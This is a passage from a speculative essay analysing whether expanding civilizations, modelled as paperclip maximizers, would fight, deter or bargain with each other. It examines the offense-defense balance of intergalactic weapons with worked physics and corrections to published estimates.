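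However, this assumes that the danger doesn't fade. If the chance of war is 1% in the first million years and halves in each million years after that, the total chance never exceeds 2%. The danger might fade roughly this way between two neighbours who have fortified their border and have nothing left to invent, but probably not between two who are still inventing weapons.

The rule also treats the strike as purely defensive, but a maximizer would want the rival's galaxies too. We should add the value of whatever it could capture to the left side, and the value of any trade it would lose to the right. This affects Korhonen's assumption that a civilization with no reason to fear retaliation has little reason to destroy anyone, since he thinks starfaring civilizations would have plenty of resources elsewhere. A maximizer can always use more resources, so it would probably turn a neighbour too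 weak to hurt it into paperclips, and only rivals that can do serious damage have a chance of deterring it.

### Whether the victim can hit back

Korhonen thinks f, the chance of punishment, is high. To escape punishment, an attacker must identify everything that matters, hit it hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid punishment by third parties. The chance of punishment is one minus the product of the probabilities of meeting these four conditions. An attacker that is 95% sure of each still faces an 18.5% chance of punishment, and one that is 90% sure faces a 34% chance. By the same formula, an attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each to get down to the 1% in the example above.

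Korhonen gives several reasons to doubt that anyone could be so sure:

- The attacker's information is old. Even with a million civilizations spread evenly through the Milky Way, they would be about 200 light years apart on average. The attacker would be aiming at a target at least 400 years out of date by the time the weapons arrived.
- A few survivors are enough to rebuild. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people growing by 1% a year would number seven billion again in little more than 700 years. At 1% it would actually take about 1,400 years, and 700 years requires growth of 2%. Either is a very short reprieve for an attacker that wanted lasting safety.
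- Others may be watching. They might be colonies of the victim's species, or strangers who decide that they don't want to live near whoever did this.
- A weak civilization may be bait. A stronger one could imitate its signals to find out who shoots at newcomers.

An attacker could judge these risks better if it had fought aliens before, but Korhonen doubts that any civilization would fight often enough to learn much and still survive.

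Based on discussions of nuclear strategy, he also suggests that the victim could deter an attack with a credible threat to between 1% and 10% of what the attacker has. That seems too optimistic if the attacker is a maximizer. A government that loses ten cities has suffered a catastrophe, whatever it won elsewhere, but a maximizer subtracts the loss from the total. It would accept an 18.5% chance of losing a tenth of its territory, an expected loss of 1.85%, for a gain of 2%.

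In *Colder Wars*, the essayist Gwern argues that deterrence would fail in space and that civilizations would almost certainly strike first. He lists four conditions that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: an attack could come from many places at once, it would be devastating, nobody could guard against it, and the victim would not see it in time to respond. He thinks all four hold even more strongly when somebody can push an asteroid toward a planet. He admits it isn't clear whether a well-armed planet could beat a well-armed asteroid, which depends on the physics of the weapons.

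The victim might have a surviving fleet in deep space that could take revenge. Gwern's main objection is that the fleet may not know whom to attack. On Earth, satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, and isotopes in the fallout can identify the country that made the bomb. But a comet from the victim's own outer solar system would carry no trace of who moved it. An attacker could also throw a comet from a second system at a third, which would then retaliate against the wrong party.

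Korhonen asks whether a victim can retaliate, and Gwern asks whether it knows whom to retaliate against. Both could be right about planets scattered through one galaxy. Attacking anonymously would be harder across the border between two maximizers, because a victim with only one neighbour within range doesn't need forensic evidence to identify the attacker. Framing someone else is easier where three territories meet.

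### Targets too large to destroy

Dark-forest reasoning was built for civilizations that live on one planet or a few. Hanson's expanders differ in ways that undermine most of it.

Civilizations can't easily hide. A commenter on *Dark Forest Theories*, a forum post, argues that they don't try. Humans have been sending out radio waves and probes for decades, and will probably one day build something far more conspicuous, such as a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. In National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, the astronomer Seth Shostak doubts that hiding would always work for those who do try, since a more advanced observer may notice signs they never thought to conceal. A maximizer that turned whole galaxies into paperclips would be making little effort to hide.

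Keeping quiet also does not stop an expander from arriving. In another forum discussion, *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?*, a commenter points out that hostile expanding aliens would not wait for a message before attacking.

A strike also can't reach everything. Suppose an attacker 100 million light years from a rival's home sees the rival begin to expand at half the speed of light, and immediately fires a weapon at almost light speed. The light took 100 million years to reach the attacker, and the weapon takes about another 100 million to reach the rival's home. By then the rival holds everything within 100 million light years of its home, which is very roughly ten thousand galaxies at the density in Hanson's model (arithmetic), so the home planet may no longer matter much.

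Full-grown territories are even larger. An attack that wrecked a thousand galaxies would destroy 1% of the smallest territory in Hanson's estimates and about 0.003% of the largest. In Korhonen's formula, such an attack would have almost no chance of permanently destroying the victim's ability to retaliate, so punishment is almost certain.

But the rival can't suddenly destroy the maximizer either, so q also falls, and with it the fear that was supposed to make both sides strike first. They might still fight over galaxies near the border, and one might slowly conquer the other, but neither has to fear being wiped out by a surprise attack. This also satisfies the condition for the folk theorems, since whoever breaks the peace will still face an opponent that has survived.

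A young civilization that hasn't yet left its planet is an exception, because a single strike could destroy it. For a maximizer, deciding to strike is hardly separate from deciding to expand. A frontier 1,000 light years away, moving at 0.9 of light speed, would arrive in about 1,100 years, only about a century after the fastest possible weapon.

Some civilizations might also never expand, but send out hidden machines to destroy any that do. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross imagined one civilization of "griefers" launching a single self-copying probe that attacks every planet with signs of technology, until the whole galaxy is sterile. In a 2015 blog post collected in *Our Future*, Hanson replies that this arrangement would be unstable. Now and then, some of the destroyers would try to grow quickly within a large volume they seemed to control. Some attempts would fail, but once one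 succeeded on a large enough scale, the other destroyers would have little chance of stopping it.

Hanson allows that the builders of the first destroyers might not have thought to program in this switch, but he doubts that would matter much. We could be fairly sure that a maximizer's destroyers would make it eventually, since hiding in an empty galaxy produces no paperclips.

### Expanding without being seen

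Hiding would work better for a civilization that expands but leaves the stars looking natural. Its territory would look empty from far away, and perhaps even from close up. Such "quiet expansionists" could hold thousands of galaxies, watch young civilizations develop, and step in only when one was about to become a rival.

It isn't obvious why a civilization would live like this, but it may want to study young civilizations, or to avoid drawing the attention of something stronger. Spreading thinly might also make it easier to keep distant colonies loyal. Or quiet civilizations might have an understanding not to convert galaxies, enforced by a coalition against any that starts, much as countries don't usually seize international waters.

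A single defector would not necessarily ruin the arrangement, because a much larger quiet majority could chase and overwhelm a small group of defectors. A bigger problem is that a civilization that leaves most starlight unused may have less energy for expansion, so louder competitors could outrun it. This problem is much less serious if everyone can get close to the maximum speed.

A maximizer that expanded quietly would lose fuel it could have used, because the stars it left untouched would keep burning. It could still stay quiet temporarily, filling space with inconspicuous machines and starting on paperclips only once its borders were settled. This would be a long version of Olson's delay, and a rival might get no warning.

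The possibility that others are expanding quietly gives a maximizer a better reason to stay suspicious than the dark forest does, because a galaxy that looks empty may already be under someone's control. But the maximizer also learns from expanding without interference. Suppose, using invented figures, that it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that quiet expansionists control its region, and a 90% chance that they would interfere with its expansion if they did. If it spreads through the region and nobody interferes, the chance that they are there falls to about 9% by Bayes' rule. Further undisturbed expansion would lower that chance again, though the maximizer would learn less about regions it hasn't reached.

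### What a deal could look like

If the maximizer and its rival can neither hide from nor destroy each other, they have a reason to negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so after a war there is usually some agreement that both would have preferred to fighting it. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they didn't reach that agreement beforehand.

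In a simple model, the disputed territory is worth 1, and the maximizer would win a war over it with probability p. War would also inflict losses of a on the maximizer and b on its rival, so the maximizer expects p − a from fighting and the rival expects 1 − p − b. Both do better than war under any division that gives the maximizer a share between p − a and p + b. With even odds and losses of 0.2 each, fighting is worth 0.3 to either side, so both gain from any split that gives the maximizer between 0.3 and 0.7.

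This range exists only if neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A maximizer meets this condition because it cares only about the expected total, so it is indifferent between getting half of the galaxies for certain and having a 50% chance of getting them all.

The agreement need not be fair. If the maximizer has a 95% chance of winning and the costs are the same, the range runs from 0.75 to 1. The rival would lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain, so it might have to accept nothing. In *An Alien War Nightmare*, a 2022 post in *Our Future*, Hanson similarly suggests that the outcome of a border war may be so obvious that the weaker side doesn't want to fight. He also suggests that two neighbours could ally against a third and share its territory. Civilizations might try to seem similar to potential allies for fear of being the one left out.

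Fearon gives three explanations for why rational parties may still go to war: they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they can't commit to a bargain, or the prize can't be divided.

**Private information.** Each side knows its own strength better than the other does, and can get better terms by exaggerating it. Suppose both believe they would win with probability 0.75, and the costs are still 0.2 each. Each then insists on at least 0.55 of the territory, so no split satisfies both. With these costs, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.4.

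A maximizer would bluff whenever bluffing produced more paperclips, so its rival could not trust anything it said. But maximizers might need to guess less than human governments do. If both had reached the technological ceiling, they would know what weapons were possible and could concentrate on counting them. They would also have a very long time to observe each other's territory. Hanson suggests in another post in *Our Future* that civilizations that never expanded could help mediate. Dozens of these quiet civilizations might have sent messages to both expanders before the two met, and those messages could give the expanders shared expectations about where to draw the border between them.

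**Commitment.** Even if both sides know everything about each other, they may be unable to trust each other's promises. One cause is a large advantage for whoever strikes first. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.2 by fighting. If the attacker wins 80% of the time, each side expects 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both of them that much. If the attacker wins only 65% of the time, each expects 0.45, so a division that gives each side at least 0.45 can last.

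A change in relative strength causes similar trouble. Suppose the odds are even now, but the rival will soon be able to win 90% of the time. It may promise not to demand more later, but nothing will make it keep the promise. The maximizer can fight now for an expected 0.3, or wait until it has to accept nearly nothing. This is Liu's technological explosion in another form, and it could lead to war even without a chain of suspicion. The problem would largely disappear at the technological ceiling, although one side might still gain an advantage by moving more matter to the border.

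Maximizers seem especially unlikely to keep promises for their own sake. A paperclip maximizer would break any treaty as soon as doing so yielded more paperclips, counting all the consequences. But it would also protect its goal from change, so its rival wouldn't have to worry about a new government with new ambitions. The treaty would have to ensure that neither side gained by cheating. It could divide the galaxies and balance the forces on each side of the border, or put the border under the control of machines that both sides had designed and inspected. A maximizer might also reveal its program to show how it would behave, but it would be hard to prove that the same program was running in a hundred thousand galaxies.

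**Indivisible prizes.** Governments sometimes fight over a throne or a holy city that they feel unable to share. Matter is easy to divide, and an agent that wants only a larger total has no attachment to a particular galaxy. If some object couldn't be split, one side could take it and give the other matter from elsewhere, or they could draw lots for it. Indivisibility is the weakest of the three explanations when applied to maximizers.

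A deal seems most likely when both sides can see each other's strength, neither gains much by striking first, and the balance of power has stopped changing. War is more likely if they meet while one is still developing quickly. In Hanson's model, frontiers meet only after a long wait, so both sides have plenty of time to mature.

### After the deal

A settled border would end much of the thinking that the rival had made worthwhile. The maximizer would no longer need to work out what the other side wants, how hard it would bargain, or which terms it might accept. The simulated species that Miller and Turchin imagine would also lose most of their use in dealing with that neighbour. If the treaty specified how to handle accidents and later changes, the parties might never need to negotiate again.

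Each side would still have to check that the other was complying, by counting weapons and watching for hidden stockpiles or unusual movements of matter near the border. If the deal relied on jointly designed machines, both sides would have to keep confirming that nobody had replaced them. A maximizer would also need to make sure that its own distant machines obeyed the treaty, because the neighbour might mistake a malfunction for an attack.

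Checking compliance with a treaty is much narrower work than deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar civilization. The inspectors would have to anticipate new ways to cheat for as long as any remained to be invented. After that, they would mostly compare measurements with a list of what the treaty allows. The maximizer would need to reopen the larger questions only when it detected a new civilization at another of its frontiers.

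## Whether attack or defense wins between galaxies

Two maximizers are likely to keep the peace at a border only if neither gains much by striking first. That depends on what military analysts call the offense-defense balance. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* describes it as the idea that some settings, such as mountains, favor defenders and others favor attackers. New technology can shift the balance, and according to the article, constellations of thousands of satellites are now shifting it toward the defender in Earth orbit. Much of the case for defense between galaxies rests on a similar idea, that something spread over many small pieces is hard to destroy.

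### A war between two equal galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, works through an imaginary war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. One civilization controls each galaxy and can use nearly all its matter and energy. He makes four assumptions:

- Known physics holds, so nothing travels faster than light.
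- The two sides have roughly equal resources.
- Both have already invented everything worth inventing.
- Both have prepared for an attack.

Millidge concludes that such a war is defense-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. An attacker could do serious damage but would almost never wipe out a prepared defender, and it would probably use more resources than it gained from the conquered galaxy. The war could last millions or even billions of years. Millidge says that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics. Some of his numbers are wrong, but correcting them leaves his main conclusion mostly intact.

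Rob Wiblin of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours presented the analysis to a wider audience in a 2026 video. He repeated most of the numbers and argued that the universe will probably end up as a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it.

The distance in the example is reasonable for a border between maximizers, because the fighting would start between the outermost galaxies on each side, though their home planets might be a billion light years apart. At the density in Hanson's model, neighboring galaxies are very roughly seven million light years apart (arithmetic), and galaxies within a group are often closer.

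### Lasers

Millidge imagines an attacker that surrounds each of its stars with a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of the star's light. The collectors power lasers all over the galaxy, which fire at the same target with a combined power of about 10^35 watts, the output of some 260 million Suns. The target gets no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

It takes about 2 × 10^32 joules to pull the Earth apart against its own gravity. At 10^35 watts, this would take about two milliseconds. Millidge gives ten microseconds and Wiblin's version gives a "few microseconds". Both figures are too short, but the error makes no practical difference because the Earth would be destroyed almost instantly either way.

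The width of the beam seems more important. Every laser beam spreads with distance, and the radius of the spot it makes is about

r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser, or its aperture. For light with a wavelength of one micrometer, a spot 300 km in radius at 2.5 million light years requires an aperture of about 10^11 meters, roughly two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge wants spots of about this size but expects apertures of thousands of kilometers to be enough, which is too small by a factor of more than ten thousand.

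Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues (2025) look for laser signals from Andromeda in *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search*. Their formula for a square array gives about 8 × 10^10 meters for the same spot, so the two calculations agree.

Two of the critiques also get this wrong. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, says the aperture must be 10^14 to 10^15 meters, but its own formula gives a spot radius of about 30 to 300 meters for an aperture that large. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), an article on a personal blog, dismisses lasers, saying that a one-kilometer aperture would spread its beam over three light years, but by its own formula the beam would be a thousand times narrower and therefore a million times more intense.

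A 300 km spot would be hard to use anyway, because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. To hit a planet the size of the Earth, the attacker would have to predict its position five million years ahead to within about 6,400 km, which requires knowing its average velocity to within about 40 billionths of a meter per second (arithmetic).

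But the attacker can widen the beam. Even if it spread 10^35 watts over a circle as wide as the Earth's orbit, the Earth would receive enough energy to boil away the oceans in about twenty seconds and break the planet apart in about two weeks. A laser 200 km wide can make a spot that size. The attacker would have to divide the power among a vast number of these lasers to keep them from melting, but their light waves wouldn't have to be in step with one another. So planets and Dyson spheres are very vulnerable, even though Millidge's own figures don't show it.

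The anonymous critique also objects that lasers spread across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle, because their signals travel no faster than light. That is true, but Millidge allows for it by assuming the attacker has plenty of notice, so it could set the firing schedule a hundred thousand years beforehand.

Another minor correction is that less of the power would arrive than Millidge thinks, because dust inside the two galaxies would absorb some of it. His estimate of about 0.1% lost seems fair for the space between galaxies, where Thomas and colleagues treat the losses as negligible. But Thomas and colleagues put the dimming from dust at 0.17 magnitudes in the Milky Way and up to about 0.5 in Andromeda, so between 54% and 86% of the power would arrive (arithmetic).

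### Why moving targets survive

Lasers have trouble hitting targets that move unpredictably. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) says that a single fast vessel can reduce threats by following an unpredictable path. Millidge applies the same point to a whole civilization.

If a habitat changes its velocity by one meter per second in a direction that the attacker can't guess, after five million years it could be anywhere within about a thousand times the Earth's distance from the Sun of its original course. That may not be enough to protect it, because if the attacker spread 10^35 watts over the whole region, the habitat would still receive more than 900 times as much power per square meter as the Earth gets from the Sun.

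With a change of one kilometer per second, the habitat could be anywhere within about 17 light years. A beam wide enough to cover that region would be a thousand times weaker than sunlight. A narrow beam would be just as useless. Millidge suggests that a laser might hit up to thousands of separate targets per second, but at a thousand 300-km spots per second, searching the region once would take about nine trillion years. (These figures ignore the pull of the galaxy's gravity, which would bend the habitat's path.)

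So against scattered machines, the attacker needs a weapon that can look for its target when it gets there.

### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile is an object thrown at a large fraction of the speed of light as a weapon. It needs no explosive because, according to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, each kilogram moving at 0.9 of light speed carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. The projectile can carry sensors and small engines, so during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight it can survey the galaxy ahead, choose a habitat and steer toward it.

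The defender may see an attack coming, since light from the launch arrives first. The warning time in years is the distance in light years multiplied by (1/v − 1), where v is the projectile's speed as a fraction of light speed. Millidge and Wiblin both give a maximum warning of 250,000 years at 0.9 of light speed, but the correct figure is about 278,000. Faster projectiles carry more energy and give much less warning.

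| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram (megatons of TNT) | Warning if the defender sees the launch (years) | Warning if first seen 1,000 light years away (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2,500,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 278,000 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 131 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 459 | 2,500 | 1 |

An attacker would try to hide the launch among its other industry and then keep the projectile cold and dark, but it couldn't hide the projectile perfectly. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculate that a very fast object scatters the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, in a way that observers might recognize from far away. Their calculation is for large spacecraft. A projectile 100 meters wide at 0.9 of light speed would scatter only about one watt (arithmetic), so a defender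 seems unlikely to detect it this way until it is very close.

Gas probably reveals the projectile much more clearly. The blog article puts the density between galaxies at about one particle in ten million cubic centimeters, compared with about one per cubic centimeter between the stars. At 0.9 of light speed, the gas between galaxies would heat the front of a projectile by about a hundredth of a watt per square meter, while the gas between stars would heat it by more than 100 kilowatts per square meter, enough to make it glow (arithmetic). A projectile coming from above or below the galaxy's disk would cross at most about a thousand light years of this denser gas before reaching a target in the disk. The defender would then have up to about a century to respond, or a decade at 0.99 of light speed.

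### Pushing a projectile off course

The defender can deflect the projectile without destroying it or absorbing its energy. A laser can blind the projectile's sensors and boil off some of its surface, so that the escaping vapor pushes it sideways. If the projectile can't correct its course, it will almost certainly fly through the galaxy without hitting anything.

According to the anonymous critique, deflecting a projectile takes more than a nudge. In its example, a defender must push a billion-kilogram projectile 100 km off course when it is one light-hour from its target. At 0.9 of light speed, the projectile would arrive in about 4,000 seconds, so the defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 meters per second. The critique's estimate of the energy required is about 10^20 joules.

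That is a lot by human standards, but the projectile carries about 10^26 joules, all of which the attacker had to supply. The defender would use about a millionth as much energy, so the critique's number supports Millidge.

A defender at the target has much less than 4,000 seconds to act, however. Light from the projectile at that distance takes an hour to arrive, and by then impact is 400 seconds away. The defender's beam needs about another 190 seconds to reach the projectile. That leaves about 210 seconds for the push to take effect, so the push must be about 19 times as strong. If the energy rises in proportion, the defender still uses less than a fifty-thousandth of the energy the attacker used. Outposts farther out could act earlier and reduce the energy needed.

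These ratios cover only the final push. The defender also has to build the lasers and sensors, keep them running, fire at decoys and replace what it loses, so its overall advantage must be smaller than a million to one. Nobody seems to have estimated how much smaller.

### Invasion fleets

To take a galaxy rather than just damage it, the attacker eventually has to send ships that stop there. These ships require more resources than projectiles because the attacker's lasers can push them at the start, but there is no friendly laser at the other end to slow them down.

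If the ship brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the braking fuel for the whole journey. Even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need about 3.4 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram of ship to stop from 0.9 of light speed. A rocket whose exhaust left at a tenth of light speed would need about 2.5 million kilograms of fuel for each kilogram of ship (arithmetic from the relativistic rocket equation).

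The critique points out that a magnetic sail avoids this problem, since it brakes against the thin gas between galaxies and needs no fuel. Millidge considers such sails in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, and argues that the drag would produce radiation in all directions and reveal the ship. A braking rocket would be at least as obvious because it points its exhaust at the defender, possibly for thousands of years. Any surviving ships would arrive in a galaxy where the defender already owns all the industry. Millidge therefore expects ships only late in a war, after lasers and projectiles have broken up the defenses.

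### How a prepared defender would live

The defender would protect itself mainly by keeping nothing important where the enemy can predict it will be. It would draw hydrogen out of its stars and divide it among billions of habitats that change course at random, each with enough fuel for billions of years. Millidge compares attacking such a civilization to "trying to punch holes in a fog." He accepts that scattering wastes some energy and slows communication between the parts of a large mind.

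The critique objects that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. This is a good argument against hiding the civilization as a whole, but Millidge's case doesn't depend on that. An attacker may know that the galaxy is inhabited and still not know where any particular habitat will be in five million years.

The defender would also want telescopes and probes throughout its galaxy and far into the surrounding halo. Some would look outward for launches and incoming projectiles, and others inward for enemy machines that had slipped through. It could spread clouds of dust along the likely directions of attack to damage projectiles and make them easier to see. It would keep spare factories switched off in obscure orbits, so that an attacker couldn't find them all in a first strike.

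Millidge's suggestion of keeping vital machines behind a massive black hole doesn't work well. He expects the hole to swallow or bend an incoming beam, but the critique is right that its gravity would bend passing light inward and concentrate it along the line directly behind the hole. Millidge offers this suggestion only as an extra, though, and the rest of the defense doesn't depend on it.

Finally, the defender would keep enough weapons to strike back, and firing a laser reveals where it came from, at least to the victim. Lubin (2016) calculates in *The Search for Directed Intelligence* that even laser systems now becoming feasible on Earth could be detectable across the observable universe. So an untraceable first strike, which is a concern when a comet is pushed toward a planet, is mostly not a problem with lasers fired between galaxies.

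The attacker can't see the results of its first laser strike for five million years. Until then, it has to decide whether to keep firing without knowing if anything is left to hit.

### Why a paperclipper would stay at home

Millidge concludes that a pure paperclipper would be unlikely to invade its neighbors once colonization was over. It would spend more energy on the war than it could gain, and end up with fewer paperclips than if it had stayed in its own galaxy. He makes an exception for attackers who hate the other side, but a paperclipper doesn't value a rival's suffering or destruction for its own sake.

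This conclusion needs more than defense dominance, however. Let d be the share of a galaxy's resources that the defender puts into guarding it, and suppose an attacker must spend A times as much to take it. If the galaxy is worth v to the attacker after the damage of the war, the attack pays when

A × d < v.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker must use 20 times the defender's resources to win (A = 20) and that a captured galaxy is worth 0.8 of an undamaged one (v = 0.8). If the defender devotes 5% of its galaxy's resources to defense, conquest takes a whole galaxy's resources and isn't worth it. If the defender devotes only 1%, conquest takes a fifth of a galaxy's resources and is well worth it. Staying at home is therefore the best policy only if the neighbors guard what they have, because an unguarded galaxy is worth taking however strongly the physics favors defense.

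### Unequal and unprepared sides

The critique calls the assumption of equal sides circular. That seems too strong, since equal sides don't guarantee that defense wins. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly matched for decades, and neither could protect its cities from nuclear missiles. But the assumption does leave out many of the cases where someone would want to attack.

In Hanson's model, the largest territories contain about 300 times as many galaxies as the smallest. This difference would hardly matter if the defender's overall advantage were close to a million to one. If the advantage were only 20 to one, a large neighbor could overwhelm a small one, though most of its forces would have to travel a very long way to reach the border. Differences in size could therefore overturn Millidge's conclusion for particular pairs of neighbors, but only if the overall advantage of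 defense is much smaller than its advantage in deflecting projectiles.

Millidge's other exception is a young civilization that hasn't yet fortified its galaxy. Wiblin stresses that humans are in an even worse position, since nearly everything we have is on one planet, whose orbit he says is predictable for billions of years. That overstates the danger a little, because small errors grow so quickly that astronomers can calculate the planets' positions only some tens of millions of years ahead, though five million years is well within that limit.

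He takes our survival as good evidence that no murderous civilization controls a nearby galaxy. It is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because even if such civilizations destroyed most inhabited planets, the survivors would still find that nobody had attacked them.

Distance protects young civilizations to some extent. If an attacker in Andromeda saw the first signs of technology in the Milky Way and immediately launched a projectile at 0.9 of light speed, it would arrive 5.3 million years after those signs appeared. By then the young civilization could have filled its galaxy and scattered its machines. The attacker would do better to destroy planets with life long before technology appeared on them, but it could do that only if it had reached the neighborhood early.

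A maximizer is more likely to have this problem at its frontier, where its newest galaxies may contain only a few machines when a rival comes within range. Whichever side fortifies first has an opportunity that lasts some hundreds of thousands or millions of years. Millidge expects short wars like this when two colonizers reach the same galaxy at about the same time. These wars would decide where the border runs but wouldn't make the mature galaxies behind it easy to conquer.

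### Saturation

An attacker might also send more projectiles than the defender can handle. Using all of its 10^35 watts, it could launch nearly a billion of the billion-kilogram projectiles every second. Deflecting each one takes 10^20 joules, so the defender could in principle deflect them all with about a millionth of that power.

But the attacker chooses where the projectiles arrive, and only the lasers within range can respond. If those lasers had less than a millionth of the galaxy's power between them, the projectiles would overwhelm them. Small projectiles would make defense harder, because a one-gram object may be as hard to track as a large one and still hits with the energy of a large atomic bomb, though dust would stop many of them.

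Saturation could therefore break a defense in chosen places. A maximizer would attack this way only if it could turn a local breakthrough into a collapse of the rest of the defense. Otherwise it would use the output of an entire galaxy to take perhaps a millionth of another one.

### War inside one galaxy

Most of the defender's advantages are smaller at shorter distances. Millidge thinks defense still has a slight edge within a galaxy, but that the balance is much closer than between galaxies.

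Aiming becomes far easier at 10,000 light years, because the attacker has to predict a target's position only 20,000 years ahead. If the habitat can change its velocity by one kilometer per second and the attacker still has 10^35 watts, a beam that covers every possible position would be about 60 times as strong as sunlight, instead of a thousand times weaker. The habitat would have to change its velocity by nearly eight times as much to weaken the beam to the strength of sunlight.

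The lasers can also be smaller. *Four years of wide-field search for nanosecond optical transients* (2024), a search for very short flashes in the sky, gives a spot radius of about 50 million kilometers for a one-kilometer laser at the same distance. At about 100 light years, Millidge's aperture of a few thousand kilometers would produce the 300-kilometer spot he describes.

Still shorter distances bring back some of the conditions that Gwern says make a first strike tempting. His example is a group of missile submarines that are close to a capital and could begin and finish an attack within half an hour. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* suggests that in a war between planets, one side could make the other give up without destroying everything, by cutting off supplies, bombing cargo ships and jamming signals. Cutting off supplies would be less effective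 against machines that carry their own fuel than against a human colony.

Short distances probably reverse the result for two rivals that share a galaxy, or at least make it uncertain. But such rivals should be rare if each civilization can fill a galaxy before another arrives.

### Probes that copy themselves

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* makes the strongest case for attack. It argues that the best weapon is a small probe that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. The attacker doesn't have to send much energy between galaxies, because the target galaxy supplies it. If each probe makes ten copies in 5,000 years, a million probes become 10^17 in about 55,000 years, enough to put hundreds of thousands around every star.

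The defender has to stop every probe. If it stops each one with probability p, the chance that at least one of N probes gets through is 1 − p^N. Against a million probes, even a defense that works 99.9999% of the time has a 63% chance of letting at least one through. Korhonen likewise assumes that no defense can work every time.

This would overturn Millidge's verdict if one probe were enough, but one probe is enough only in an empty or neglected galaxy. In an inhabited galaxy, the probe has to find unwatched material and build a factory unnoticed. The blog article cites an older design that takes 500 years to make each copy, but a defender with a station every ten light years could notice the work and attack within decades.

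Suppose a probe that gets through has a 1% chance of copying itself before the defender finds it. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that any of the million probes starts a colony falls from 63% to about 1%. The attacker could send a hundred million probes, but the defender might also improve its inspections. The article suggests putting defenses at every star system instead of relying on a perimeter.

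The probes also have to work after a very long journey. At a tenth of light speed the trip takes 25 million years, during which radiation would flip every bit in an unprotected computer's memory several times. Copying introduces more errors. If each generation has a 99.9% chance of making a perfect copy, only about 37% of probes still match the original after a thousand generations. Some of the altered probes may stop fighting and only make more copies of themselves. A mature civilization could presumably control these errors with repair and constant checking, so they make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

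Replicating probes give a defender good reason to always watch every part of a galaxy. They seem unlikely to defeat a defender that does so, unless they can grow somewhere it can't inspect.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

Millidge's analysis depends most heavily on the assumptions that known physics holds and that technology has finished developing. A critic could fairly say that Wiblin's presentation gives a civilization millions of years ahead of us the ships, lasers and bullets of today's engineers. Faster-than-light travel would remove the warning times and the problem of aiming at targets' old positions. It might also help the defender by letting distant forces come to its rescue, so nobody can say which side would benefit more.

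Physicists have also considered a much stranger possibility, vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, an extreme enough event might in theory create a bubble of lower-energy space that would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy all ordinary matter in its path. Nobody knows whether any machine could trigger this. Cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies than our accelerators reach without triggering it, which suggests that it would be very difficult at best.

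Scattered habitats, dust clouds and lasers would not protect against such a bubble, which would arrive with almost no warning. But a maximizer couldn't use it to conquer anything, because the bubble would destroy the galaxies the attacker wanted, then spread into the attacker's own territory and destroy its paperclips too. The weapon would be useful mainly as a threat by a rival that was about to lose everything anyway. If it were possible, it would discourage conquest, but even a perfectly guarded galaxy would be safe only as long as its neighbors preferred not to destroy it.

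An unknown weapon that did selective damage would be worse for the defender. If it could destroy scattered machines without warning, leave the matter usable and take few resources to send, it would reverse Millidge's conclusion even between equal and well-prepared neighbors. His assumption that technology is finished rules out such surprises only if both sides have found every weapon that physics allows. A maximizer that stopped its research early would be exposed to any weapon its rival later discovered.

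## What arming a border would cost

Defense between galaxies may take few resources, but a maximizer still has to spend them, because an unguarded galaxy is worth taking. In the most pessimistic account, Hanson's *An Alien War Nightmare* (in *Our Future*), civilizations that know nothing about each other could waste most of what they own on weapons.

### Hanson's nightmare

Hanson expects expanding civilizations to come close to the best possible technology within a few million years. Like Millidge, he expects them to keep anything valuable moving unpredictably, and he adds that they would avoid stars an enemy might be able to blow up. The side with more military resources near the fighting would then usually win.

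The border between two civilizations matters if a shared origin helps each side cooperate internally. Both sides would then expect more fighting at the border than elsewhere, and each would have a reason to tax its interior and send the proceeds there. If the parts of a civilization trusted each other no more than they trusted strangers, every part would be equally wary of all its neighbors, and the border would be no different from anywhere else.

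A civilization can expand at half the speed of light because it launches only tiny seeds, which grow by using whatever they find, but an arsenal can't be sent this way. Hanson suggests that moving cargo faster than about 2% of light speed might take an absurd amount of energy, unless the energy used to accelerate it can be recovered when it arrives.

He doesn't derive the 2%, but it looks reasonable. In principle, the energy from fusing one kilogram of hydrogen into helium could accelerate about 35 kilograms of cargo to 2% of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, each kilogram of cargo would require fusing about 22 kilograms of hydrogen (arithmetic). A maximizer that could turn matter entirely into energy would need only about 0.15 kilograms of matter per kilogram of cargo, plus whatever it took to stop.

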